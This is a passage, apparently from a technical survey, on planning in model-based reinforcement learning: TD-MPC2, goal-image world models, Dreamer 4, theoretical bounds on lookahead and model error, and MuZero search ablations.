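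Three steps are a tiny part of the future that the agent is trying to optimize. On one standard set of simulated robots, TD-MPC2 uses a discount factor of 0.99, so a robot that earns a reward of 1 on every step has a return of 100. The three predicted rewards contribute 1 + 0.99 + 0.98 = 2.97 of this, and the value network Q supplies the other 97.03. The search can greatly improve the next few actions, but nearly all of the agent's estimate of long-run return comes from what Q learned from past experience. If Q gives a dangerous state a high value, a three-step search will do little to correct the error.

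The agent trains its model with a self-prediction loss like EfficientZero's, plus losses for reward and value. It keeps five value networks and computes each training target from the lower estimate from two chosen at random, which counteracts overestimation. *Temporal Difference Learning for Model Predictive Control* (2022), which introduced the first TD-MPC, starts the horizon at 1 and lengthens it as training proceeds, because a long rollout through an untrained model is mostly error.

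In this design, the planner chooses the actions that the agent executes, but Q learns the returns of the policy network, which performs worse than the planner. *Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control* (2025) documents the gap between the two. The planner can also favor states that Q overrates. *Beyond Policy Alignment* (2026) counters this by lowering the final value where the value networks disagree. Hansen and colleagues had tried a similar penalty on an agent trained on recorded data from 80 tasks. At one strength it raised the average score from 56.5 to 62.0, but at ten times that strength the score fell to 44.1.

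In 2023, Hansen and colleagues tested TD-MPC2 on 104 simulated tasks, using the same settings for all of them. It outscored DreamerV3 and the leading model-free methods in all four groups of tasks. On the hardest manipulation task, picking up any of 74 everyday objects, it succeeded more than 60% of the time, while the other methods failed to learn it with the same amount of experience. Each result comes from three training runs. A single agent with 317 million parameters also learned 80 tasks at once.

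Newer planners have outperformed TD-MPC2, including IGP on the dog and humanoid tasks. *HaM-World* (2026) keeps the short planning horizon and the value estimate at the end of it, but changes the world model. When a model repeatedly takes its own predictions as input, predicted states that should differ can become too similar for the planner to tell good action sequences from bad ones. HaM-World uses equations from classical mechanics to limit this problem. Its average score on six control tasks was 10.3% higher than TD-MPC2's.

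### Planning towards a picture

TD-MPC2 needs a reward for every task it learns. For a household robot, someone would have to define one for each chore, and a photograph of the finished result is often easier to provide. A goal-image planner encodes the photograph as a latent state, z_g, and looks for the action sequence whose predicted end state, ẑₕ, comes closest to it. Goal distance takes the place of reward:

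goal distance = ‖ẑₕ − z_g‖²

This is the sum of the squared differences between the two arrays of numbers. In the puck example, it would be (a − 3)².

DINO-WM encodes images with DINOv2, a vision network pretrained on a large collection of pictures, and leaves it unchanged. It trains only a predictor, using recorded trajectories without rewards, and plans with CEM. Zhou and colleagues tested it on six simulated environments, including mazes and rope manipulation. On the hardest tasks, it improved on earlier methods by 45% on average.

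Training an encoder from scratch is harder, because the agent can reduce its prediction error to zero by encoding every image as the same array. Every plan then has a goal distance of zero. Researchers call this collapse. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) prevents it with a second loss term that spreads the encodings out in a many-dimensional bell curve. The model has only 15 million parameters and trains on one GPU in a few hours. It represents an image with about 200 times fewer tokens (the units a transformer processes) than DINO-WM, and plans up to 48 times faster than models that rely on a large pretrained encoder.

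Planning toward a goal image has also worked on physical robots. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a video encoder trained on more than a million hours of internet video and a predictor, V-JEPA 2-AC, trained on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. Robot arms in two laboratories used the predictor to pick up and place objects from image goals, with no further training.

These planners are hard to rank from published success rates. On Push-T, one of the most widely used tests, the agent pushes a T-shaped block into position. LeWorldModel's success rate on it is 96% in Yuan and colleagues' table and 85% in Li and colleagues'. Song, Gu and colleagues (2026) report 59% in *LaLa-World*, where they retrained the competing models and used the same planning settings for all of them. Comparisons within one paper are safer, though a new method usually does best in the paper that introduces it.

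In tests by Song and colleagues on five simulated tasks, their own model averaged 72%, DINO-WM 62% and LeWorldModel 28%. Their model takes actions as sentences, such as an instruction to move 2 left and 4 up, so one predictor can learn from robots with different controls. They also turned the world models of DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 into goal-image planners, which averaged 30% and 18%. They trained both without the rewards that these models normally learn from, so the scores are little evidence of how either agent performs in normal use. The results do suggest that goal distance is a good guide only if the encoder arranges states suitably.

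Even with a good encoder, goal distance measures resemblance to the goal rather than the number of steps left. A position just behind a wall can look very close to the goal but be many steps away. A value function could learn the difference, but these planners generally don't use one at the end of the rollout. Bai (2026) encountered this problem in *LeMario*, using a hobby version of LeWorldModel for Super Mario Bros. The planner could move Mario to within a few pixels of a nearby goal, but it could not reliably get him past the first major obstacle when the goal was distant.

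One remedy is to plan at two levels. The planner in *Hierarchical World Models with Implicit Dynamics* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) first searches for a chain of intermediate states, each reachable from the one before, and then for the actions that connect them. On long tasks, it performed 135% better than a planner using a single-level model.

Because the formula contains only the final state, a plan that hits something on the way scores as well as one that doesn't, as long as the final picture looks the same. To make the robot avoid collisions, the designer has to add a term for the states in between.

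### Training a policy on imagined rollouts

The Dreamer agents plan in the background, like Dyna, and train a policy that then acts without search. Researchers call the agents' rollouts "imagined" because the policy chooses every action inside the model rather than in the real environment.

Earlier Dreamers use a recurrent state-space model. *DreamTest* (2026) describes the model's state as having two parts: a running summary of the past and a random part that represents what the summary doesn't determine. During training, one network infers the random part from the latest observation, while another learns to predict it without that observation. Imagined rollouts use the second network because they have no observations.

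The agent repeats four steps:

1. It acts in the environment and stores what happens.
2. It trains the world model on the stored experience.
3. It starts from stored states and lets the policy act inside the model for a limited number of steps.
4. It trains a value function on the imagined rewards, and trains the policy to earn higher imagined returns.

For step 4 it needs a target value for every imagined state. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the usual formula, called the λ-return (λ is the Greek letter lambda):

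Ĝₜ = rₜ + γ[(1 − λ)V(sₜ₊₁) + λĜₜ₊₁]

The agent computes the targets backwards from the end of the rollout. At λ = 0, each target uses only one imagined reward and the current value of the next state. At λ = 1, it uses all the imagined rewards, plus a value for what comes after the last step. λ is typically 0.95.

In the corridor, one imagined trip down B with γ = 0.9, λ = 0.95 and all value estimates still at zero gives s₃ a target of 10. The target for s₂ is 0.9 × 0.95 × 10 = 8.55, and the target for s₁ is 7.31. The target for B itself is 6.25, which is below the true value of 7.29 but already above A's 5. With λ = 0, the same trip would have changed only the target for s₃.

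Early versions of Dreamer improve the policy much as gradient-based planning improves an action sequence. According to the survey *World Models*, they pass value gradients back through the imagined trajectory. These gradients adjust the policy network's weights instead of the actions in one plan, so the improvement carries over to later decisions.

After training, the agent no longer needs to predict future states, but it still needs part of the world model to keep track of the current state. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) separates this state estimation from the imagined rollouts.

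### Dreamer 4

The third Dreamer appeared in *Nature* in April 2025. It learned by interacting with its environments, and it collected diamonds in the video game Minecraft, a task that requires a long series of tools and materials. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) presented the current version, Dreamer 4, that September. Dreamer 4 attempted the same task without playing the game during training. The researchers wanted to avoid such interaction because a partly trained policy can be unsafe on a physical robot.

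Dreamer 4 replaces the recurrent model with a transformer of about two billion parameters, counting the part that compresses the images. Its training has three phases. First, the world model learns to predict video from 2,541 hours of recorded human play. Next, the network learns to imitate the players' actions and to predict rewards for 20 tasks, such as obtaining a particular item. Finally, the agent practises on imagined rollouts, which update only the small output networks for the policy and the value while the transformer stays frozen.

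A policy trained entirely inside a model has many chances to exploit the model's errors, and no real outcomes to correct it. Dreamer 4 has two safeguards. The loss penalizes the policy for moving away from a frozen copy of the imitation policy, which keeps it close to what people did. The researchers also trained the final model's predictions on ordinary play, without the extra recordings of successful tasks used for imitation, because a model trained mostly on successes would predict success too often.

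They then ran the agent in the real game for 1,000 one-hour episodes, each starting in a random world with no items. It made a stone pickaxe in more than 90% of episodes and an iron pickaxe in 29%. It obtained diamonds in 0.7%, or about seven episodes, which made it the first agent to do so from recorded data alone. An imitation agent built on Google's Gemma 3, a pretrained vision-language model, made an iron pickaxe in 11%. The third phase, practice on imagined rollouts, raised Dreamer 4's success rates and shortened the time it took to reach each item.

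To test the world model separately, a person used a mouse and keyboard to attempt 16 tasks inside it, such as building a wall or riding a boat. The person completed 14, compared with 5 in the best earlier model of Minecraft. The model generates 21 frames per second on a single GPU, fast enough for live play. But it retains only the last 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change for no reason.

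It also needs few recordings that include the player's actions. When given actions for only 100 of the 2,541 hours, the model gained 85% of the accuracy that a full set of actions adds by one measure of image similarity, and all of it by another. Most internet video has no record of actions, so this could greatly enlarge the supply of training data. Hafner and Yan have since left Google DeepMind and founded Embo, which trains humanoid robots with world models. Faisal (2026) reports in *Ex-DeepMind Duo's Robot-Brain Startup Embo Raises $110 Million Seed* that the company raised $110 million in November 2026.

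The diamond result is weaker evidence of long-range planning than it may seem. An experienced player needs about 20 minutes, or 24,000 actions, to find a diamond. Dreamer 4's discount factor of 0.997 gives an effective horizon of roughly 333 actions, or 17 seconds of play, so a reward for the diamond would be worth practically nothing at the start of an episode. The agent learned to do a set of intermediate tasks, each with its own reward, and it reaches the diamond because Hafner and colleagues prompt it with those tasks in a fixed order that they chose.

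## What has been proved about looking ahead

TD-MPC2 searches three steps ahead and uses a value function to estimate the return after that. A planner like this can lose return because its value function or world model is wrong, or because its search misses the best plan. Theorists have proved upper bounds on the loss from each cause. Most are worst-case bounds, which hold for every environment that meets the assumptions and are often far above the loss in a typical one.

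### An exact model with an imperfect value function

Suppose that the model is exact, the search always finds the best plan in it, and the value function is wrong by at most ε in any state. Compared with an optimal policy, an agent that searches h steps ahead and replans after every action loses at most

2γʰε / (1 − γ)

The value estimate enters a plan's score only after h steps of discounting, so the score is off by at most γʰε. The best action's score can be too low by that much and another's too high by the same amount, so the chosen action can be up to 2γʰε worse than the best one. If every action falls short by at most this much, the discounted shortfalls add up to at most 2γʰε(1 + γ + γ² + …), which equals the bound. Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2001) prove this last step in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*.

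With ε = 1, the bound takes these values:

| Horizon h | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 198 |
| 3 | 14.6 | 194 |
| 10 | 7.0 | 181 |
| 50 | 0.1 | 121 |

At γ = 0.9, searching ten steps ahead removes most of the possible loss in return. At γ = 0.99, going from one step to ten lowers the bound by less than 9%, about as much as making the value function 9% more accurate. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no return can then exceed 100, so the ten-step bound of 181 guarantees nothing. The bound falls below 100 only at a horizon of 69. TD-MPC2 uses a horizon of 3 with γ = 0.99, so this theorem can't explain why its search works as well as it does.

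The bound also takes the value function as given, but many agents alternate between estimating the value of their current policy and improving the policy by one-step lookahead. If each estimate is off by up to ε, the long-run loss can reach 2γε/(1 − γ)², according to a standard result in *TD-M(PC)²* (2025). With ε = 1, the loss can reach 180 at γ = 0.9 and 19,800 at γ = 0.99.

Longer lookahead helps more in tasks of fixed length. *Online Planning with Lookahead Policies* (2019) analyses an algorithm that computes values only at every h-th step of a T-step task, with an error of up to ε each time. The loss is at most 2(T/h)ε. In a 100-step task, increasing the lookahead from one step to ten lowers this bound from 200ε to 20ε, because errors enter at 10 steps instead of 100.

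### What it costs to find a good plan with a simulator

Finding the best plan is hard when actions have random outcomes and the number of states is huge. Kearns, Mansour and Ng assume only an exact simulator, which takes a state and an action and returns a reward and a randomly drawn next state. Their algorithm, sparse sampling, draws C next states for each of the k actions. It does the same from every state it reaches, down to depth h, and gives the states at the bottom a value of zero. It then works back up, averaging over the C samples for each action and taking the highest average as the state's value.

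With k actions, C samples per action and a search depth of h, the search takes roughly (kC)ʰ simulator calls. For 4 actions, 10 samples each and a depth of 5, that is 40⁵, or about 10⁸. Kearns and colleagues proved that for any desired accuracy, some choice of C and h brings the agent's return that close to the optimum from every state. The choice depends on the discount factor, the size of the rewards and the number of actions, but not on the number of states, which can be infinite.

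This works because the samples don't have to reproduce the whole distribution of next states. They only have to give roughly the right average value, and the accuracy of an average depends on how many samples there are and how widely their values range. Each level of the tree adds a new sampling error, λ, to the error from the level below, and discounting shrinks both:

errorₙ₊₁ = γ(λ + errorₙ)

The sampling errors therefore total at most λ/(1 − γ), and the guess of zero at the bottom level has less effect with each level added.

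The guarantee is of little practical use. Suppose a designer wants a return within 1 of the best, with γ = 0.9, four actions and rewards between 0 and 1. The formulas in the proof then require a depth of 79 and about 6 × 10¹⁰ samples per action, or some 10⁹⁰⁰ simulator calls. Drawing fewer samples at deeper levels reduces the number of calls to about its square root. If the outcome of each action is certain, one sample per action is enough, and a tree with four actions and a depth of 5 has only 1,024 paths.

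No algorithm can avoid the exponential growth without information beyond what the simulator provides. Kearns and colleagues prove this using a binary tree of depth h with a reward at one randomly chosen leaf and zero everywhere else. The simulator doesn't indicate where the reward is, so any algorithm has to try a number of paths proportional to 2ʰ, which is about a billion when h is 30. MuZero can plan with a few hundred simulations because its policy and value networks guide the search. The theorem doesn't cover search with such guidance, which helps only as far as the networks are accurate.

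### Tree search converges, but sometimes absurdly slowly

Sparse sampling spends as much effort on bad actions as on good ones. In 2006, Kocsis and Szepesvári introduced UCT in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning* to concentrate effort on promising actions. UCT works like the tree search in MuZero but has no policy network. It gives each branch a bonus proportional to √(ln N / n), where, as in MuZero's rule, N counts visits to the node and n counts visits to the branch. Kocsis and Szepesvári stated that, for tasks of fixed length with an exact simulator, the chance of picking a wrong action falls to zero as the number of simulations grows.

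*Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Shah, Xie and Xu, 2019) points out a gap in the original proof for this search method. One step requires an independence that doesn't hold above the bottom of the tree. Returns at the bottom are independent draws, so their average settles quickly. Higher up, the return from a branch depends on the search's choices further down, which keep changing.

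They repaired the result by using a larger bonus, proportional to N^(1/4)/n^(1/2), which makes the average at the root converge. If the value estimates at the bottom of the tree are wrong by up to ε₀, the error at the root is at most δε₀, where δ is below 1, plus a term that shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of simulations. Enough simulations therefore give a better value estimate than the one the search started from, which supports AlphaZero's practice of training a network on the results of its own search. AlphaZero's bonus, √N/n times the prior, also grows as a power of N instead of a logarithm, but the proof covers neither that exact rule nor the use of priors.

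Later work has relaxed the assumptions of the repaired proof, which applied to environments where each action has only one possible outcome. Cömer, Blüml and colleagues (2025), in *Polynomial Regret Concentration of UCB for Non-Deterministic State Transitions*, extended it to random outcomes with fixed probabilities. *Power Mean Estimation in Stochastic Continuous Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) covers continuous actions with random outcomes. *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) proves convergence for a search that gives bad outcomes more weight than a plain average does. These results still assume an accurate simulator, so they don't show that search with a learned model finds the best action in the real environment.

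Convergence in the limit also doesn't mean that a few hundred simulations, or even a few billion, are enough. *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (Coquelin and Munos, 2007) describes a simple task on which UCT does terribly. The agent makes up to 20 choices between stopping and continuing. Stopping at the first choice gives a reward of 0.95, at the second 0.90, and so on down to 0 at the last, while continuing all 20 times gives 1. The best path therefore looks worse at every step until the end. UCT keeps returning to the early exits, and its bonus for the long path grows so slowly that the number of simulations before it first finds the reward of 1 is a tower of exponentials whose height increases with the length of the chain.

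*Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants* (Orseau and Munos, 2024) corrects an oversight in the 2007 proof and extends the result to AlphaZero's selection rule. Under that rule, the number of visits to each node on the long path must be at least proportional to the square of the number to the next. For a sequence of 20 choices, with equal priors and a bonus constant of 4, the paper's formula gives at least 2²⁵⁶ simulations, or about 10⁷⁷, while trying every sequence would take about a million. (The paper prints an even larger number for this case, apparently because it uses natural logarithms where the formula calls for base 2.)

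This trap is easy to escape. A program that never revisits a finished branch avoids it, and so might one whose policy network has learned to favour continuing. Coquelin and Munos also proposed a version of UCT with much larger bonuses near the root. Its worst case is far better, but it tries both actions at the root almost equally often for a time that grows exponentially with depth, even when one is plainly better. UCT seems to do much better on ordinary trees. On random game trees, Kocsis and Szepesvári found that the number of simulations it needed grew roughly as the square root of the number of move sequences, about the same as for alpha-beta search.

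### How one-step model errors add up

When the model is learned, even a perfect search can choose badly. The basic result here is the simulation lemma, which Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trace to a 1998 paper by Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh. It compares the value of one fixed policy in the model with its value in the real environment. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, prove a convenient form of it:

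gap in value ≤ (largest one-step error) / (1 − γ)

The one-step error is the model's error in predicting the next reward plus γ times the true value of the next state. Suppose that the model predicts rewards correctly but puts a share εₘ of the probability on the wrong next states. A wrong next state can cost up to the whole remaining return, which is at most Rmax/(1 − γ), where Rmax is the largest possible reward. The gap is then at most

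γεₘRmax / (1 − γ)²

One factor of 1/(1 − γ) comes from how much reward a single model error can lose, and the other from the number of steps at which an error can occur. With εₘ = 1% and rewards of up to 1, the gap is at most 0.9 out of a possible 10 at γ = 0.9. At γ = 0.99 it is at most 99 out of 100, so a model that is 99% accurate at each step could in principle be almost worthless for planning. The same reasoning bounds the error in a predicted safety cost, which is also summed along the rollout.

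If a model's estimate of a policy's value can be off by up to some gap, a planner that uses the model to choose between policies can lose up to twice that gap. The model may underestimate the best policy by the full gap and overestimate a worse one by the same amount, leading the planner to choose the worse one. Choosing a policy because the model overestimates its value is called model exploitation.

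The lemma requires the error to be small for every action in every state, and a model trained on the agent's own experience, like MuZero's, may not meet that condition. But the lemma also treats all errors as if they pushed the value in the same direction, when in practice many cancel out.

*Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (2020) combines all three sources of loss in one theorem:

loss ≤ 2/(1 − γʰ) × [C + εₚ/2 + γʰεᵥ]

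Here εᵥ is the error of the value function, εₚ is the loss from the search missing the best plan, and C is the effect of model errors over h steps. The denominator is 1 − γʰ instead of 1 − γ, which fits an agent that carries out all h planned steps before searching again. Such an agent makes one flawed choice every h steps, while an agent that replans at every step can make one each time.

*TD-M(PC)²* gives the formula for C:

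C = Rmax Σ γᵗ t εₘ + γʰ h εₘVmax

The sum runs from t = 0 to h − 1, and Vmax is the highest possible value. The factor t appears because the rollout has had t chances to leave the true path. With a 1% error per step, it has up to a 10% chance of having left the path after ten steps.

If Vmax is Rmax/(1 − γ), the model's contribution to this theorem's bound is the same for every horizon, so the theorem doesn't support the claim that a long horizon is dangerous when the model is poor. C simplifies to γεₘRmax(1 − γʰ)/(1 − γ)², the factor 1 − γʰ cancels, and the contribution is 2γεₘRmax/(1 − γ)². A short horizon involves fewer model errors per plan but more plans. The value function's contribution shrinks as h grows, so only εₚ can favour a short horizon in this bound, because longer plans are harder to search.

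### Planning with a smaller discount factor than the task's

Jiang and colleagues showed that an agent can perform better by looking less far ahead when its model is estimated from limited data. They distinguish the task's discount factor, γ_eval, which is used to judge the agent's return, from the planner's discount factor, γ, which can be smaller. With such a model, planning with a smaller γ can increase the return even when it is judged by γ_eval. If the model is exact, a smaller γ can save computation but can't improve the result.

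Their theorem assumes that the planner knows the rewards, estimates the transition probabilities from n observations of each action in each state, and then follows the policy that is best in this model. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss is at most

(γ_eval − γ)Rmax / [(1 − γ_eval)(1 − γ)] + [2Rmax / (1 − γ)²] × √[log(2|S||A||Π|/δ) / (2n)]

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions.

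The first term accounts for the loss from ignoring later rewards. It equals Rmax times the difference between 1/(1 − γ_eval) and 1/(1 − γ), so it is zero when γ = γ_eval. In the corridor example, an agent that plans with a discount factor of 0.7 chooses action A, worth 5, even though B is worth 7.29 under the task's discount factor of 0.9. The agent loses 2.29 even if its model is perfect.

The second term is a statistical version of the simulation lemma. Quadrupling the number of observations halves it. It grows quickly with γ because of the factor 1/(1 − γ)², which is 100 times larger at γ = 0.99 than at γ = 0.9. When data are scarce, lowering γ can therefore reduce the second term by more than it increases the first.

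The symbol |Π| stands for the number of policies that could be optimal under some transition probabilities, given the rewards. At γ = 0 there is only one, barring ties, which takes the highest immediate reward in every state. The set of these policies can only grow as γ rises, and with 10 states and 2 actions it eventually includes at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies. Jiang and colleagues compare this to overfitting in ordinary machine learning, because the more candidate policies a planner has, the more likely it is that one of them looks good in the estimated model by luck.

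This explanation accounts for only a small part of the advantage of a small γ, because |Π| appears in the formula inside a logarithm inside a square root. With δ = 5%, going from 1 policy to 256 raises the second term by only about 35%. Most of the advantage comes from the way errors accumulate over time.

To test the prediction, Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random tasks with 10 states, 2 actions and γ_eval = 0.99. For each task they drew 1,000 datasets of 5, 10, 20 or 50 trajectories, each with ten random actions. They estimated a model from each dataset, found the best policy in that model for values of γ from 0 to 0.99, and measured each policy's loss in the true task. In a typical task, the loss was lowest at an intermediate γ. The best γ rose with the amount of data, both on average and in almost every individual task. The average over all tasks stayed well below 0.99 even with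 50 trajectories. A planner that doesn't know the true task can choose γ by holding back part of its data and checking which value does best on that part. This came close to the best fixed choice for each amount of data.

Arumugam and colleagues found the same pattern in a replication and also showed how loose the bound is. For these random tasks, the bound is lowest at the full γ = 0.99 only with more than 900,000 observations of each action in each state. The largest datasets in the experiment had about 25 on average. With so few, the bound is lowest at γ = 0, which ignores the future altogether, but intermediate values did best in the experiment. The theorem therefore predicts the direction of the effect correctly but doesn't help in choosing γ.

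The theorem also concerns small tasks with a separate estimate for every state and action. A neural network generalises between states, and its errors have sources other than sampling noise. The agent in the theorem shortens its horizon by discounting later rewards more heavily. TD-MPC2 shortens its rollouts but keeps the later rewards in its value function, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly.

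Several papers have built on this work. Jiang, Singh and Tewari, in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, identify features of the rewards and transitions that limit the loss from planning with a short horizon when the model is accurate. Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues (2022), in *POMRL*, consider an agent that faces a series of related tasks and combines data from all of them. Its models improve from task to task, so it can plan further ahead in later ones. Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, find that a shorter horizon may be especially useful when the agent can't observe the full state.

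### How far ahead benchmarks require an agent to look

In the worst case, an agent has to try nearly every sequence of actions, yet ordinary learning algorithms solve many benchmarks quickly. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, set out to explain why. They listed every state and transition in 155 deterministic tasks from three standard collections (67 Atari games, 55 Procgen levels and 33 MiniGrid mazes), some with tens of millions of states. This let them compute the optimal policy exactly and compare it with simpler ones.

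In 104 of the 155 tasks, an agent can act optimally by choosing the action that would give the highest return if it behaved completely at random afterwards. This was true of 80 of the 95 tasks where PPO, a popular model-free algorithm, found an optimal policy within five million steps, but only 24 of the 60 where it failed.

To measure how far a task is from this easy case, Laidlaw and colleagues analysed a deliberately simple algorithm. From the current state, it tries every sequence of k actions, follows each one with random actions to the end of the episode, and repeats this m times to get an average return. It fixes the first action of the best sequence and moves on to the next step. In a task with A actions and T steps, this takes T²Aᵏm steps of experience in total. The effective horizon is

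H = k + log_A(m)

for the cheapest k and m that find an optimal policy at least half the time. With three actions, one step of exhaustive search and 81 random rollouts per action, H is 1 + 4 = 5. The experience needed is then T²Aᴴ, compared with roughly TAᵀ in the worst case.

A task can have late rewards and still have a short effective horizon H, because the random rollouts run to the end of the episode. Suppose each correct action earns a point, but the agent receives the points only at the end. Random play after a correct first action still scores higher on average than random play after a wrong one, so H stays small. If only one exact sequence earns anything, random play almost never finds it, so H is close to the episode length T.

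For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, H is at most 10.2, which gives a bound of about 180 million steps of experience. The worst-case bound is about 10²⁵. PPO and DQN, another model-free algorithm, each needed fewer than 1.5 million steps. Across the tasks that PPO solved, the rank correlation between the bound based on H and the experience PPO needed was 0.81, compared with 0.69 for the best earlier bound and 0.24 for the worst-case one. The bound based on H was typically within a factor of about 31 of the experience PPO needed, and within a factor of about 67 for DQN.

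Nearly all of the 155 tasks needed exhaustive search over only a few steps, with random play used to judge what came after. This fits the success of planners with short horizons, though Laidlaw and colleagues measured how hard the tasks are for agents that learn without a model. They also limited episodes to between 10 and 200 steps to keep the number of states manageable, and left out random outcomes and continuous actions. They couldn't compute the effective horizon for full-length Atari games, so they ran the simple algorithm on seven of them. It beat both PPO and DQN in two games and at least one of them in three more.

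## Experiments that remove, reduce or add search

Laidlaw and colleagues found that most benchmarks need exhaustive search over only a few steps. If so, an agent should lose little when its search becomes shallower or smaller. Researchers have tested this by changing or removing the search and measuring the effect on the agent's score.

### MuZero with parts of its search removed

MuZero uses search to choose moves during training, to produce targets for its policy network, and to choose moves at test time. In 2020 Hamrick and colleagues tested these uses separately and together on eight tasks: the Atari games Ms. Pacman and Hero, the small maze game Minipacman, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, Go on a 9×9 board, and three simulated bodies (Acrobot, Cheetah and Humanoid). They trained each version ten times on each task. They scaled the scores so that a randomly initialised policy gets 0%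 and the full MuZero gets 100%.

| Searches for training targets | Searches for moves in training | Searches at test time | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 46.7% |
| Yes | No | No | 68.5% |
| No | Yes | No | 66.7% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 90.3% |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 100% |

The version in the top row still uses its world model, but looks only one step ahead when it computes training targets. It is close to a model-free agent that learns a value for each action. Searching throughout training raised the median by 43.6 points, while searching at test time added 9.7.

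Search during training gave the agent better training targets, which helped more in Cheetah, Sokoban and Go, and better experience, which helped more in the other five tasks. The experience was better because an agent that makes good moves reaches situations that a weaker one never sees. In Hero and Minipacman, the agent did best when it used search only to choose moves during training. At test time, search made a large difference only in Acrobot and Go.

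Hamrick and colleagues then limited the depth of the tree during training, keeping the number of simulations the same, and tested the resulting policy network without search. Depth made little difference on most tasks. Deeper trees helped in Acrobot, Ms. Pacman, Sokoban and Go, though trees two steps deep produced a reasonable policy even in Sokoban and Go. In Minipacman, deeper trees made the policy worse.

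A simpler search did about as well as the full one everywhere except in Go. It used the pUCT rule only to choose the first action, then sampled later actions from the policy network. This search doesn't require building a tree, so it is much easier to spread over many processors.

The number of simulations mattered more than their depth. Agents trained with very few simulations per move generally learned worse policies, although two were enough for Ms. Pacman. On many tasks, too many simulations also hurt performance.

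### Why more search at test time added so little

The trained agents normally ran between 10 and 50 simulations per move, or 150 in Go. When Hamrick and colleagues raised the number to 625 on the seven tasks other than Go, the median score fell by 4.7 points. An inaccurate world model could explain this, because a larger search goes deeper and relies on longer chains of predictions.

In one experiment, the environment's own simulator, which makes no errors, replaced the learned model. The median gain over the normal agent was only about 2 points. The score on Ms. Pacman more than doubled, but the simulator also contained information the agent couldn't observe, such as when the ghosts would become dangerous again.

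A more serious problem appeared with breadth-first search, which tries every action in turn, including those to which the policy network gives low probability. Sokoban has five actions, so with five simulations the agent tries each one once and takes the one with the highest estimated value. Even with the exact simulator, this agent did far worse than the policy network without search. The value network was the only learned component the agent still used, so the errors had to come from there.

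Hamrick and colleagues suggest the value network is least accurate after actions the policy rarely takes, because it was trained on few examples of what follows them. Suppose one of five actions is worth 0.8 and the network values it correctly. The other four are worth 0.3, but each has an independent 20% chance of being estimated at 0.9. The chance that a bad action gets the highest estimate is then 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. MuZero's normal search mostly avoids this error because the policy network steers it away from unlikely actions.

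This makes search less useful in unfamiliar situations, where one might expect it to help most. In another experiment, agents learned Minipacman on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and then played on new ones. Search with the learned model improved scores slightly up to 125 simulations per move, then scores dropped sharply. Search with the exact simulator helped more, especially for agents that had seen few mazes, but scores levelled off well below what training on the new mazes would have achieved, and began to fall at 3,125 simulations.

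The study covered one agent design, and its environments were mostly deterministic and fully observable. Gumbel MuZero has since made training with very small search budgets more reliable. The study found that a search can fail because of inaccurate value estimates even when its model is perfect, and this applies to any planner that uses a value function.

### A policy trained with search keeps part of the benefit

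The agent that scored 90.3% doesn't search when it plays, but its policy network was trained throughout to imitate search. The remaining 9.7 points therefore measure what search during play adds to a policy that has already learned from search, not how much planning contributed to the agent's skill. In the corridor example, an agent could find by search that B is worth 7.29 and store that number. Switching off its search afterwards would change nothing, even though it had found the value by planning.

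Removing search from training has the opposite problem, because it changes almost everything else too. The agent collects different experience, so its world model and value network learn from different data. Hamrick and colleagues also gave each version the same number of learning steps, so the versions that searched more used more computation. The one-step version might have closed some of the gap if it had trained for longer with an equal amount of computation.

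A network trained on the results of search can play strong chess without searching. In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) used the engine Stockfish to score the legal moves in positions from 10 million games, which gave about 15 billion examples. They trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict the scores. It plays the legal move with the highest predicted score, without looking at any replies. Against people on the website Lichess, it reached a rating of 2,895 in blitz (fast chess), which is grandmaster level.

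Stockfish used search to produce every one of those scores, so the result shows that a network can store much of what a search finds. It doesn't show that an agent could reach this level without search at any stage. Search during play also helped. In the same study, AlphaZero was stronger than the transformer when it ran 400 simulations per move, but much weaker when it used its networks without search.

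*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how far training can replace search in Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides. An agent trained with ten times more computation could play equally well with about 15 times less computation at test time. This result comes from AlphaZero-style agents on boards no larger than 9×9, and the rate may well differ in other games. Training is done once, while search uses computation at every decision, so extra training makes most sense for an agent that will make many decisions.

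In robotics, *Beyond Action Prediction* (Du, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes HIJP, which plans toward a goal image. It predicts future states but doesn't search or compare alternative plans. One network predicts an action from the current image and the goal image, and a world model predicts the state that follows. The two alternate until they have a five-step plan, which the agent executes before planning again. HIJP learns from recorded trajectories by taking a random later image as the goal and predicting the action that the recorded agent took.

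Du and colleagues tested HIJP on four tasks, with goals between 10 and 75 steps away. HIJP succeeded in 86.8% of episodes, compared with 81.9% for INTACT, another planner that can work without search, and 78.0% for DINO-WM, the best planner that searched at test time. HIJP also planned 1.9 to 16.5 times faster than LeWorldModel with the cross-entropy method (CEM). On the nearest goals in Reacher, a task with a two-jointed arm, HIJP succeeded only 48% of the time, compared with 70% for PLDM, which did search.

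HIJP also differs from its competitors in how it learns its image encoding, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing search. It does show that a planner can do well on these tasks without searching at test time.

### Most planners search more than they need to

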